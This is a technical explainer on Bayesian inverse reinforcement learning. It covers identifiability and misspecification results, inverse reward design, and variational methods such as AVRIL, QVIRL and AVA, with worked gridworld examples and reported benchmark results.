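In the earlier column of cells, with γ = 0.9, an analyst considers two reward functions equally likely. Under "bottom only", entering the bottom cell earns 1 and nothing else earns a reward. Under "either end", entering the top cell also earns 1. The analyst watches an agent start from cell B four times, and its first move is down three times and up once.

Under "bottom only", moving down from B is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.729. Under "either end", both moves are worth 0.9, so the four choices have probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 for any value of the rationality coefficient α. Under "bottom only", their probability depends on α. At α = 10, the agent would move down with probability 0.847, so the four choices have probability 0.847³ × 0.153 = 0.093. The posterior probability of "bottom only" is then 0.093/(0.093 + 0.0625), or about 60%.

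| Assumed α | Probability of the choices under "bottom only" | Posterior for "bottom only" | Posterior after 40 choices in the same proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.073 | 54% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.093 | 60% | 98% |
| 30 | 0.006 | 8% | About 1 in 20 billion |

An analyst who thinks the agent is fairly unreliable explains the upward move as a mistake, while one who thinks it rarely errs takes the move as strong evidence that the agent also likes the top. More data makes both analysts more confident but doesn't resolve their disagreement.

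The choice of α can also change how a machine acts on the inferred reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy optimal for the posterior's average reward function has the smallest expected loss. After four choices, the average reward for the top cell is 0.40 at α = 10 and 0.92 at α = 30. Walking down to the bottom from cell A is worth 0.81, so a machine there would walk down at α = 10 but leave at the top at α = 30, which earns nothing if the truth is "bottom only".

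### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Some reward functions predict identical behaviour, so no number of observations can separate them. The best-known example is potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In a trajectory's discounted return, the Φ of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. Φ is zero where episodes end, so only the starting state's term remains, and the returns of all trajectories from the same start change by the same amount.

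In the column, let Φ be 1 in cell C and 0 elsewhere, and apply it to the "bottom only" reward function. Moving from B into C now earns 0.9, moving back up from C earns −1, and entering the bottom from C earns 0. In every cell, the difference in value between the two moves is unchanged, so a Boltzmann-rational agent behaves identically under both reward functions at every α, even though the new one seems to describe an agent whose goal is C rather than the bottom.

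*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward function, even with infinite data and a correct behavioural model with a known α. Under these assumptions, a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, the agent would value it the same whether the rewards were 1 and 0 or 100 and −99.

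Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less about the reward than Boltzmann-rational behaviour does. If leaving the column at the top earned 0.5 instead of 0, the best policy would still be to go down from every cell. But a Boltzmann-rational agent with α = 10 would mistakenly move up from A 4.3% of the time instead of 0.03%, so the frequency of its mistakes would distinguish the two rewards.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the candidate reward functions lead to the same policy. If the environment changes, they can lead to different ones. If the probability of heads fell to 40%, the action in the coin example would be worth 0.4 under one reward function and −19.4 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, the learned reward function can imply essentially any average reward. This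 result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, although shaping can still cause problems.

Observing the same agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity about its reward function, as Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed for optimal agents in 2016. This method requires a known, correct behavioural model.

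### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the analyst knows how the person turns goals into actions. They call this unknown rule the planner, p. It includes all the person's skill and biases, and it maps a reward function R to a policy, p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the analyst knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

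Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is one line, since a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π will do. For an agent that always moves down the column, at least four explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the bottom | It looks ahead and picks the best move |
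| To avoid the bottom | It looks ahead and picks the worst move |
| To make downward moves | It maximises immediate reward |
| Nothing | It always moves down |

The natural response is Occam's razor, a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. For any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into the third or fourth explanation in the table. These explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Turning "seeks the bottom and plans well" into "avoids the bottom and plans perfectly badly" takes only two minus signs, so a reasonable account of a person and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

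Both results hold for programming languages that can express these manipulations briefly, which Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable. They admit that someone could devise a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the simplest misleading explanation, which is that the agent has no preferences.

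Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the account people would endorse is *more* complex than the misleading ones. They argue that human biases are intricate and that a full account would have to include their details. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. A short program might still extract the right account from a person's complete policy, since that policy includes everything they would say about their own values. But the program would have to treat what people say about themselves as better evidence than what they do, and Armstrong and Mindermann say the analyst must supply assumptions of this kind.

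These theorems support a weaker conclusion about practice than the title suggests. A difference of ten bits in program length changes a simplicity prior by a factor of about 1,000, so two explanations of "comparable" complexity can have very different probabilities. The theorems don't establish which would be more probable. More importantly, IRL in practice doesn't rely on simplicity alone. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers mostly choose good routes, which excludes drivers who always choose the worst route by their own preferences, and their predictions were useful.

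The theorems do show that the sign of the inferred reward comes from the behavioural model's assumption that agents tend to get what they want. An analyst relies on this assumption to conclude that the agent likes the bottom, and watching the agent for longer can't test it. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption in plain cases, such as a driver heading for the airport. It is least secure where people disagree about whether someone has an unusual goal or is making a mistake.

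Evidence from inside the agent can sometimes help identify its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either because she expects to win money or because she expects to lose and wants to flatter her opponent. She acts the same way in both cases but uses a different algorithm. Reading the algorithm would reveal her motive if its variables mean what their names suggest, which is hard to establish for a brain and also a problem for a trained network.

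### How wrong may the behavioural model be?

Most analysts fix a behavioural model and hope it is close enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines what happens when a person's behaviour follows one model and the analyst assumes another. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to the mistake if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one.

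An inference method that assumes the person is perfectly optimal tolerates no mistakes. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best action in each state more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their errors. It ranks all policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though the assumed value of α can be wrong.

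This tolerance for α does not extend to the worked example, where α reversed the conclusion because the example allowed only two reward functions of fixed size. If the reward for the bottom could take any value, an analyst who assumed α = 30 would infer a reward of about 0.21 from 75% downward moves, and one who assumed α = 10 would infer about 0.64. They would disagree about how strongly the agent prefers the bottom, but they would rank all policies in the same order.

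Systematic biases do break the condition. Suppose someone would be better off exercising, by their own standards, but stays on the sofa eight evenings out of ten. A Boltzmann model fitted to this behaviour will assign the sofa a higher reward than exercise, and another hundred evenings like these will only strengthen that inference.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities if the learned reward function must have exactly the right optimal policies. Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a small error is not guaranteed to do little damage, contrary to what they had expected. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1.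 At 0.5, the two are nearly unrelated. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, they cannot guarantee that the distance between the learned and true reward functions stays below 0.5.

This can happen in the column. Suppose we apply potential shaping to "bottom only" again, but with Φ = 100 in cell C. The reward is now 90 for moving from B into C, −100 for moving back up, and −99 for entering the bottom. At γ = 0.9, the behaviour is the same as under "bottom only". At γ = 0.89, the shaping terms no longer cancel exactly. Moving into C and back is worth 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1, so the best policy goes back and forth between B and C forever. An analyst who is wrong about the discount factor by 0.01 could therefore infer a reward function whose best policy never reaches the goal.

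But this reward function needs rewards of about 100 that cancel almost perfectly at one particular discount factor. Few people would consider it as an account of anyone's goals, and a prior that favours small or sparse rewards would give it almost no weight. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one. Their theorems show that the data alone do not protect against these results, but they leave open how often a sensible prior would.

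Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. At α = 1, someone who values an option at 0.01 more than its alternative picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it at 0.01 less picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model in which the policy varies smoothly with the reward can exclude such reversals. However, their measure of distance between rewards ignores the size of the stakes, and in this example the options differ in value by only 0.01.

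Experiments give a less extreme picture. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Lawrence Chan and others tested many models from behavioural psychology in 2021. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Other researchers have built IRL methods for people who discount the future hyperbolically or who dislike risk. In 2019, Rohin Shah and others tried to learn the behavioural model from data, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

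### What a posterior can express

When two reward functions predict the same behaviour, their likelihoods are equal, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If an analyst initially considers "bottom only" three times as probable as its shaped version, it will still be three times as probable after a million observations. The posterior stays spread over all the equivalent reward functions, which shows that the behaviour has not settled which one is correct, while a method that returns a single answer hides this.

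The posterior can also represent doubt about the planner, but only if the analyst includes planners in the model. The likelihood of a policy is then an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

If the prior gives every planner the same probability as its opposite, which treats a reward function R as the original planner would treat −R, then the observed behaviour is equally likely under R and −R. If the two were equally probable at the start, they remain so. This result is accurate but does not help to choose between them. A prior that favours competent planners does help, but the preference then comes from the analyst's assumption rather than the behaviour. Fixing a single behavioural model also builds in an assumption, which is harder to see because the posterior leaves out the alternative models.

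If the behavioural model is wrong, the posterior is misleading. Its width measures uncertainty about the reward function *assuming the model is correct*, and it shrinks as data accumulate even when the model is wrong. After 40 choices in the column, the analyst who assumed α = 30 was almost certain of "either end", and nothing in the posterior revealed the error. Making the model more flexible, for example by putting a prior on α, makes this kind of error less likely. But it also lets more pairs of goals and biases explain the same choices, which leads back towards Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Bayesian methods let an analyst choose how flexible to make the model and state that choice explicitly.

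### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation cannot supply. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Identifying a small set of these might be enough for the data to determine the rest.

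One candidate assumption is that people's planning is close to noisy rationality. Shah and others built this into their learning method, which starts from a noisily rational model and adapts it to systematic biases. Another is that people's considered statements about their own mistakes are usually right. Both are plausible, but the second fails for a person who is reliably wrong about their own motives. The errors an analyst is willing to risk depend on what the inferred reward is for.

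### Combining several kinds of evidence

People also reveal what they want by comparing options, correcting a robot's movements or switching it off. In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a common treatment of such signals, called reward-rational choice. Each signal c counts as a choice from a set of signals C that the person could have given, and a function ψ translates each into the robot behaviour that it implies:

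$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, \mathbb{E}[R(\psi(c))])}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\alpha\, \mathbb{E}[R(\psi(c'))])}$$

For a demonstration, the alternatives are the other trajectories the person could have shown. For an emergency stop, the only alternative is to let the robot continue. Suppose stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth −2 under one reward function and 2 under another. A person with α = 1 presses the button 88% of the time under the first and 12% under the second. With equal priors, one press raises the probability of the first reward function to 88%. Since every signal has a likelihood of the same form, the analyst can multiply the likelihoods.

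Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence about a reward function reduces the ambiguity when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. They also find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so evidence from different environments may help more than another kind of signal from the same one.

In theory, comparisons can determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, if a judge with Boltzmann noise and a known α makes infinitely many judgements between stretches of behaviour of any length. Comparing a single step with doing nothing fixes the zero point, which comparisons between whole replies to the same prompt leave open. The noise helps because how often the judge prefers an option shows how much better it is. At α = 1, a 73% preference means a lead of one point, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only which option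 is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If judges make mistakes for other reasons, such as fatigue, the same percentages give the wrong scores.

Reward-rational choice also requires the analyst to specify the right set C of options. If the analyst includes an option the person didn't know about, the person's failure to choose it wrongly counts as evidence against it. Rachel Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors and found that some are catastrophic for the inference, while others do little harm.

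### A designer's stated reward as evidence

Designers often write down a reward function directly, and the usual practice is to take it literally. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward function as an observation about the true one. A designer probably chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If $\tilde R$ is the stated reward function and $R^*$ the true one, the likelihood is:

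$$P(\tilde R \mid R^*) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, \mathbb{E}[R^*(\tau) \mid \tau \text{ from an agent that optimises } \tilde R \text{ in training}]\big)$$

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a yard with only grass and paving. The stated reward function gives points for deliveries and takes some away for driving on grass. The robot then goes to work in a garden with flower beds. The stated reward has no penalty for driving over flowers, but the test yard had no flowers, so the robot would have behaved equally well there whether the true penalty is 0 or 10 points. The designer was therefore equally likely to choose this reward function in both cases, and the posterior probabilities of the two penalties are the same as the prior ones. If these are 50% each, the expected penalty for crossing the flowers is 5 points, so a detour that loses 1 point is the better choice.

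The method makes the robot uncertain about what the designer's instructions left out, and a cautious robot can act on that uncertainty. It works only if the possible true rewards include one in which flowers matter, so the robot must be able to represent flower beds. It also assumes a model of how designers behave. If the designer tested the reward function carelessly or copied it from another project, the function is weaker evidence than the formula assumes, and the robot would be too confident about grass and paving.

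## How does variational inference make Bayesian reward inference scale?

Sampling a posterior over reward functions takes a lot of computation because an algorithm such as PolicyWalk needs the best policy under each reward function it tests. This is manageable when the states fit in a small table, but with neural networks, each candidate reward function needs its own training run. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a run easily takes hours and that sampling needs thousands of them. At one hour each, 5,000 runs would take about 200 days, and a single chain can't do them in parallel because each proposal depends on the last.

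Variational inference alone still leaves the planning problem. The probability of the demonstrations depends on the optimal action values Q*, so raising the ELBO requires working out how Q* changes when the reward function changes slightly. Doing this by differentiating through a whole training run is impractical.

### From values back to rewards

Planning is slow only in the direction from rewards to values. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward directly:

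$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In the column of cells with γ = 0.9, moving down from B has a value of 0.9 and leads to C, where the best move has a value of 1. The reward for moving down from B is therefore 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Repeating this subtraction for every state and action recovers the whole reward function.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this shortcut in a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes action values instead of rewards, uses them to compute the probability of the demonstrations, and converts them into rewards to apply the prior. This avoids repeated planning, but the sampler still needs a long chain of samples and becomes slow when there are many unknown values.

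### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar's method, approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), trains two networks together. A reward encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the reward in each state. A Q-network outputs a single value for each action and predicts the demonstrator's choices through the Boltzmann formula. For each recorded transition, in which the demonstrator takes action a in state s and then a′ in s′, training maximises:

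$$\log \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q(s,b)}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a)) \,\|\, p(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The first term makes the recorded actions likely, and the KL term keeps the encoder's distribution q close to the prior p. The last term is a soft constraint that ties the networks together. It is large when q assigns high probability to Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), the reward implied by the Q-network. Without this constraint, the Q-network would only imitate the demonstrator and the encoder would return the prior. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that avoiding the inner planning loop speeds up training by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples a Markov chain would need.

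The shortcut has a cost, because each reward function has its own optimal values and AVRIL learns only one set. This makes the width of its posterior hard to interpret. Suppose the two networks agree exactly on a reward and the prior is a standard normal distribution. The terms that involve the encoder's variance v are then:

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2} \log v - \frac{v}{2}$$

This is largest at v = 1 − λ. At λ = 0.1 the variance is 0.9, close to the prior's variance of 1. At λ = 0.9 it is 0.1, and at λ = 1 or above it is zero. Repeating the same transition multiplies both terms by the same factor, so the variance in this simple case depends on the user's choice of λ and not on the amount of evidence.

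Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, using it to predict whether doctors put an intensive-care patient on a ventilator and gave antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision among the methods compared. Its inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which is medically sensible. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so these results can't show whether the posterior was accurate. In a small gridworld, AVRIL was most uncertain about states that rarely appeared in the demonstrations, as it should be, but this doesn't establish that the amount of uncertainty was right.

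### QVIRL

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present QVIRL, a method that puts the posterior directly on the optimal action values. The rearranged Bellman equation then turns each possible set of values into a reward function.

For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over the values of any group of state–action pairs, in which pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated values.

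The correlations are necessary because the value of an action depends on the values that follow it. Suppose an action has a mean value of 0.9, the next state has a mean value of 1, and each has a standard deviation of 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the mean reward is 0. Its standard deviation is 0.40 if the two values are independent but only 0.13 if their correlation is 0.9. Ignoring the correlation would overstate the uncertainty about the reward about threefold.

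The next state's value is a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 approximation, which replaces the maximum of two Gaussians with a Gaussian that has the correct mean and variance, then handles further actions one at a time. If two independent values each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their maximum has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.83. A simpler method would use the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. In this example, it would give the next state a mean value of 0 instead of 0.56, which would make the inferred reward too high. Bajgar and colleagues found that this simpler method also worked well in most cases.

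The probability of a demonstrated action is another obstacle, because the Boltzmann formula has no exact average over Gaussian values. With two actions, QVIRL approximates it by:

$$P(a) \approx \sigma\left(\frac{\alpha\, d}{\sqrt{1 + 0.304\, \alpha^2 v}}\right)$$

Here d is the difference between the two mean values and v is the variance of that difference. At α = 2 and d = 1, an analyst who knew the values exactly would give the better action a probability of 88%. If each value has a standard deviation of 1, the probability falls to 86% when their correlation is 0.9 and to 75% when they are independent. Bajgar and colleagues also tried sampling the values with the reparameterisation trick, but training became slow and unstable.

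QVIRL then maximises the log probability of the demonstrations minus the KL divergence from the reward posterior to the prior. This objective resembles the ELBO but isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log evidence, because it averages over the values before taking the logarithm rather than after. Experiments are therefore needed to test how close the result comes to the true posterior.

### A test against sampled posteriors

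Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random gridworlds of 64 states each. In each, a simulated expert with α = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps. The reference was 5,000 posterior samples from ValueWalk, an earlier method by Bajgar and others. The table also shows how often the true reward fell inside each method's 90% credible interval, a range that contains 90% of the posterior probability.

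| Method | Distance from sampled reward posterior | True reward inside 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities inside 90% interval | Log density of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 0.49 | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though Bajgar and colleagues had adapted it to use the known transition probabilities and tuned λ on separate gridworlds to match ValueWalk as closely as possible. In a nine-state example, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where the sampled posterior's was between 40 and 64. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 made nearly every variance collapse, and lowering it to 0.1 made AVRIL return the prior.

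QVIRL's 90% coverage is weak evidence that it used the demonstrations correctly, because the true rewards came from the same distribution that the methods used as their prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have covered about 90% of the true rewards. If the prior's standard deviation was 3, as seems likely from the other numbers, its average log density would have been about −2.52, barely worse than ValueWalk's. The five short demonstrations visited at most 25 of the 64 states and gave little information about the rest. QVIRL's distance from the sampled posterior and the quality of its policies are better evidence.

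### The cost of caution

A posterior over rewards lets a machine avoid actions that could turn out badly. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which one tile on the shortest route has an unknown reward. After one demonstration, a policy based on the average reward crosses the tile, because crossing is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the machine instead subtracts two standard deviations from the tile's average reward, crossing is worth 2.7, so the machine takes the detour.

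In the 100 gridworlds, they compared policies that maximise the average return against risk-averse policies, which maximise the average return over the worst 10% of cases in each method's posterior. On their scale, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average of the worst 10% under the sampled posterior |
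|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 14.0 |

With QVIRL, caution lowered the true return by about 4 points and improved the worst cases by only 0.7, which is well within the statistical error. It also lowered the average return over the sampled posterior by about 17 points. With ValueWalk, caution improved the worst cases more and didn't lower the true return. Bajgar and colleagues infer that QVIRL represents the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its average. A risk-averse policy depends on those extremes, so it needs more than a good fit on average.

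The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases. It passes through states that no demonstration visited, where the posterior still assigns some probability to large negative rewards.

### Larger tasks

ValueWalk can't serve as a reference in larger environments, so the remaining tests measure how well each method imitates the expert. In Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and Highway (driving in traffic), QVIRL matched the expert with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL and two imitation methods did, and its results varied less over ten runs. The other methods caught up once they had 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in Highway.

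QVIRL learned to play two Atari games from raw images and 20 demonstrations per game, scoring 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. QVIRL also gave the expert's actions in unseen games a higher probability than any other method did. According to Bajgar and colleagues, no earlier Bayesian IRL method had learned from raw pixels. Training on one graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

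These tasks need two further approximations. QVIRL estimates the next state's average value from one recorded transition, which is exact only in a deterministic environment. It also compares the posterior with the prior only at sampled states, which means choosing a new weight for that comparison. Bajgar and colleagues criticise AVRIL for depending on λ, but QVIRL's posterior could depend on this weight in large environments, where they had no reference posterior to check it against.

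Bajgar and colleagues tested their own method under conditions that suited it. The Atari experts were trained agents that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula. The experts in the other tasks followed the same formula, and QVIRL received the correct α. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when the behavioural model is right, but they don't test how well it works when people make systematic mistakes. In a separate gridworld test with wrong values of α, it was safer to assume that the expert was slightly less rational than it really was, especially with few demonstrations.

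### Choosing which demonstrations to request

An analyst can also use a posterior to choose the most informative demonstration. In the earlier example, the analyst thought "bottom only" and "either end" equally likely. Suppose the analyst can choose where an agent with α = 10 starts. From C, both reward functions predict the same first move, so observing it doesn't help distinguish them. From A, the agent goes up 0.03% of the time under "bottom only" and 87% of the time under "either end". The expected information gain, which is the average reduction in the entropy of the posterior, is 0.49 from A, 0.07 from B and 0 from C, so the analyst should ask for a demonstration that starts in A.

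Active inverse reinforcement learning only works if the posterior's uncertainty estimates are reliable. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a variational method's estimates were too unreliable for this. Its experiments used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead and reran the sampling from scratch after every new demonstration, which would be impractical in a large environment.

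Bajgar and colleagues tested whether QVIRL could take over this role. In random gridworlds with up to 30 requests, it learned nearly as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, they started with one full demonstration, then let QVIRL choose from 100 candidate starting points for further ten-step segments. Choosing them to gain information about the reward or to reduce the risk of a large loss worked much better than choosing at random. The expert must be able to start from any chosen state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but often impossible with a person.

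### What other methods treat as random

Several methods use variational inference to learn rewards without producing a posterior over reward functions.

| Method | What is random | What its spread represents |
|---|---|---|
| AVRIL | The reward in each state | Intended as uncertainty about the reward, but depends heavily on λ |
| QVIRL | The optimal action values, and through them the rewards | Uncertainty about what the expert wants |
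| Gui and Doshi's bound | Whether an action is optimal | Doubt about whether the action came from the expert |
| Distributional IRL | The reward received on each occasion | Variation that remains however much data there is |

*A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gui and Doshi, 2023) uses Levine's optimality variable and estimates the probability that an action is optimal in two ways. One is a classifier trained to tell the expert's actions from the learner's. The other applies the function σ to the action's advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than usual in that state. Training adjusts the reward r to bring the second estimate closer to the first. For example, if the classifier gives an action a probability of 0.8, training moves the reward towards a value that makes the advantage 1.39, since σ(1.39) = 0.8.

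The method produces a reward model and a policy, but no distribution over the reward functions that could explain the expert's behaviour. Gui and Doshi argue that it handles careless experts well because it minimises the reverse KL divergence, which is mode-seeking. But the optimality variable has only two values, so a flexible enough reward model can match its probability exactly, and the forward and reverse divergences then have the same minimum.

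With near-optimal demonstrations, Gui and Doshi's method had the highest average return on all five simulated control tasks. With noisier demonstrations, it beat the demonstrator by 11.7% to 15.6% on three tasks and fell short on the other two. On a harder task, in which a robot arm feeds a person, it scored 88, compared with 118 for the expert and −30 for the next best method. These returns measure the learned policy and don't show that the inferred reward was right. Gui and Doshi acknowledge that they haven't established how close their bound is to the true log probability, and that training may not converge.

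*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats the reward as inherently random, like a slot machine's payout. More demonstrations should narrow a Bayesian posterior but not this distribution, because the reward really does vary.

Matching average returns can't reveal such variation, so Wu and colleagues compare whole distributions. Let $F_E(z)$ be the probability that the expert's return is at most z, and $F_\pi(z)$ the same for the learner. Their method looks for rewards that reduce:

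$$\int \max\big(0,\, F_E(z) - F_\pi(z)\big)\, dz$$

This integral is zero if the expert is at least as likely as the learner to earn more than any threshold z. Suppose the expert always earns 1 and the learner earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their average returns are equal, but the integral is 0.5 because only the learner ever earns more than 1. The learner's policy maximises a measure of return that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, plus an entropy bonus.

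In a small gridworld, a simulated risk-averse agent went to a goal with a reliable reward nine times out of ten and to a goal with a variable reward the other time. Wu and colleagues' method recovered both the average reward and the variance at the second goal. They fault a Bayesian baseline for missing the variance, but Bayesian IRL isn't designed to estimate it. The same choices would also fit an agent that doesn't mind risk and expects a lower reward from the second goal. Wu and colleagues can infer variance from avoidance because they assume a particular attitude to risk. They acknowledge that demonstrations alone don't determine a unique reward.

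Their derivation also blurs the distinction in the table. They introduce the reward distribution as an approximate posterior, whose spread should represent uncertainty about the reward, but then interpret that spread as variation in the reward itself.

In a test on 159 recorded sequences of mouse behaviour, the average inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average levels of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The method was not given the dopamine measurements. On simulated robots with rare, large penalties, the method scored 3,469 on a running task and 886 on a hopping task, close to the experts' 3,540 and 892, while plain imitation scored 2,828 and 346. The experts had learned to avoid bad outcomes, so the method's assumption about risk suited these tasks.

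### Rewards for language models

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) apply AVRIL to text in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. The state is the text so far and the action is the next word. They add two output layers to a language model, one for the value of every possible next word and one for the mean and standard deviation of the reward at each step. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one also scores unfinished text.

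Their method, approximated variational alignment (AVA), can learn from good examples alone, using AVRIL's objective unchanged. For pairs of replies with a preferred $y^+$ and a rejected $y^-$, it maximises the following at each step, leaving out scaling constants:

$$\log \pi(y^+_{t+1}) - \log \pi(y^-_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda \log q(Q_t - \gamma Q_{t+1})$$

Here π is the Boltzmann policy that the values imply, and each word's probability depends on the text before it. Cai and colleagues derive a bound that contains the log probability of *not* producing the rejected replies. Their training objective instead subtracts the log probability of the words in those replies, so it is no longer an ELBO. They also add to the objective σ of the difference between the two replies' final rewards, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred reply wins. AVA therefore supplements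 the Bradley–Terry model more than it replaces it.

The experiments trained small reward models based on GPT-2 and BART and measured how often each model gave the preferred reply a higher score. One of the comparison methods, Preference Transformer, also scores intermediate steps.

| Data and starting model | Bradley–Terry | Preference Transformer | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-2 | 70.0% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
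| Harmlessness, BART | 69.0% | 71.3% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-2 | 69.4% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Helpfulness, BART | 67.6% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Summaries, BART | 59.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% |

Removing the prior and the soft constraint lowered AVA's accuracy in all six cases, by between 0.8 and 9.5 points. This suggests that the terms borrowed from AVRIL help, although the results table gives no error margins. A version that learned only from the preferred replies apparently did best in two cases. However, five of its six accuracies match, to two decimal places, those of a variant that also used the rejected replies, so a reporting error may explain that result.

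The improvement mostly disappeared when Cai and colleagues used the reward models to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model fine-tuned with AVA won 9.2% of harmlessness comparisons against one fine-tuned with a Bradley–Terry reward and lost 9.1%, with the rest tied. It won 1.8% and lost 1.0% on helpfulness, and won 18.5% and lost 15.2% on summaries. The results against DPO were similarly close when they used AVA to train the language model without a separate reward model.

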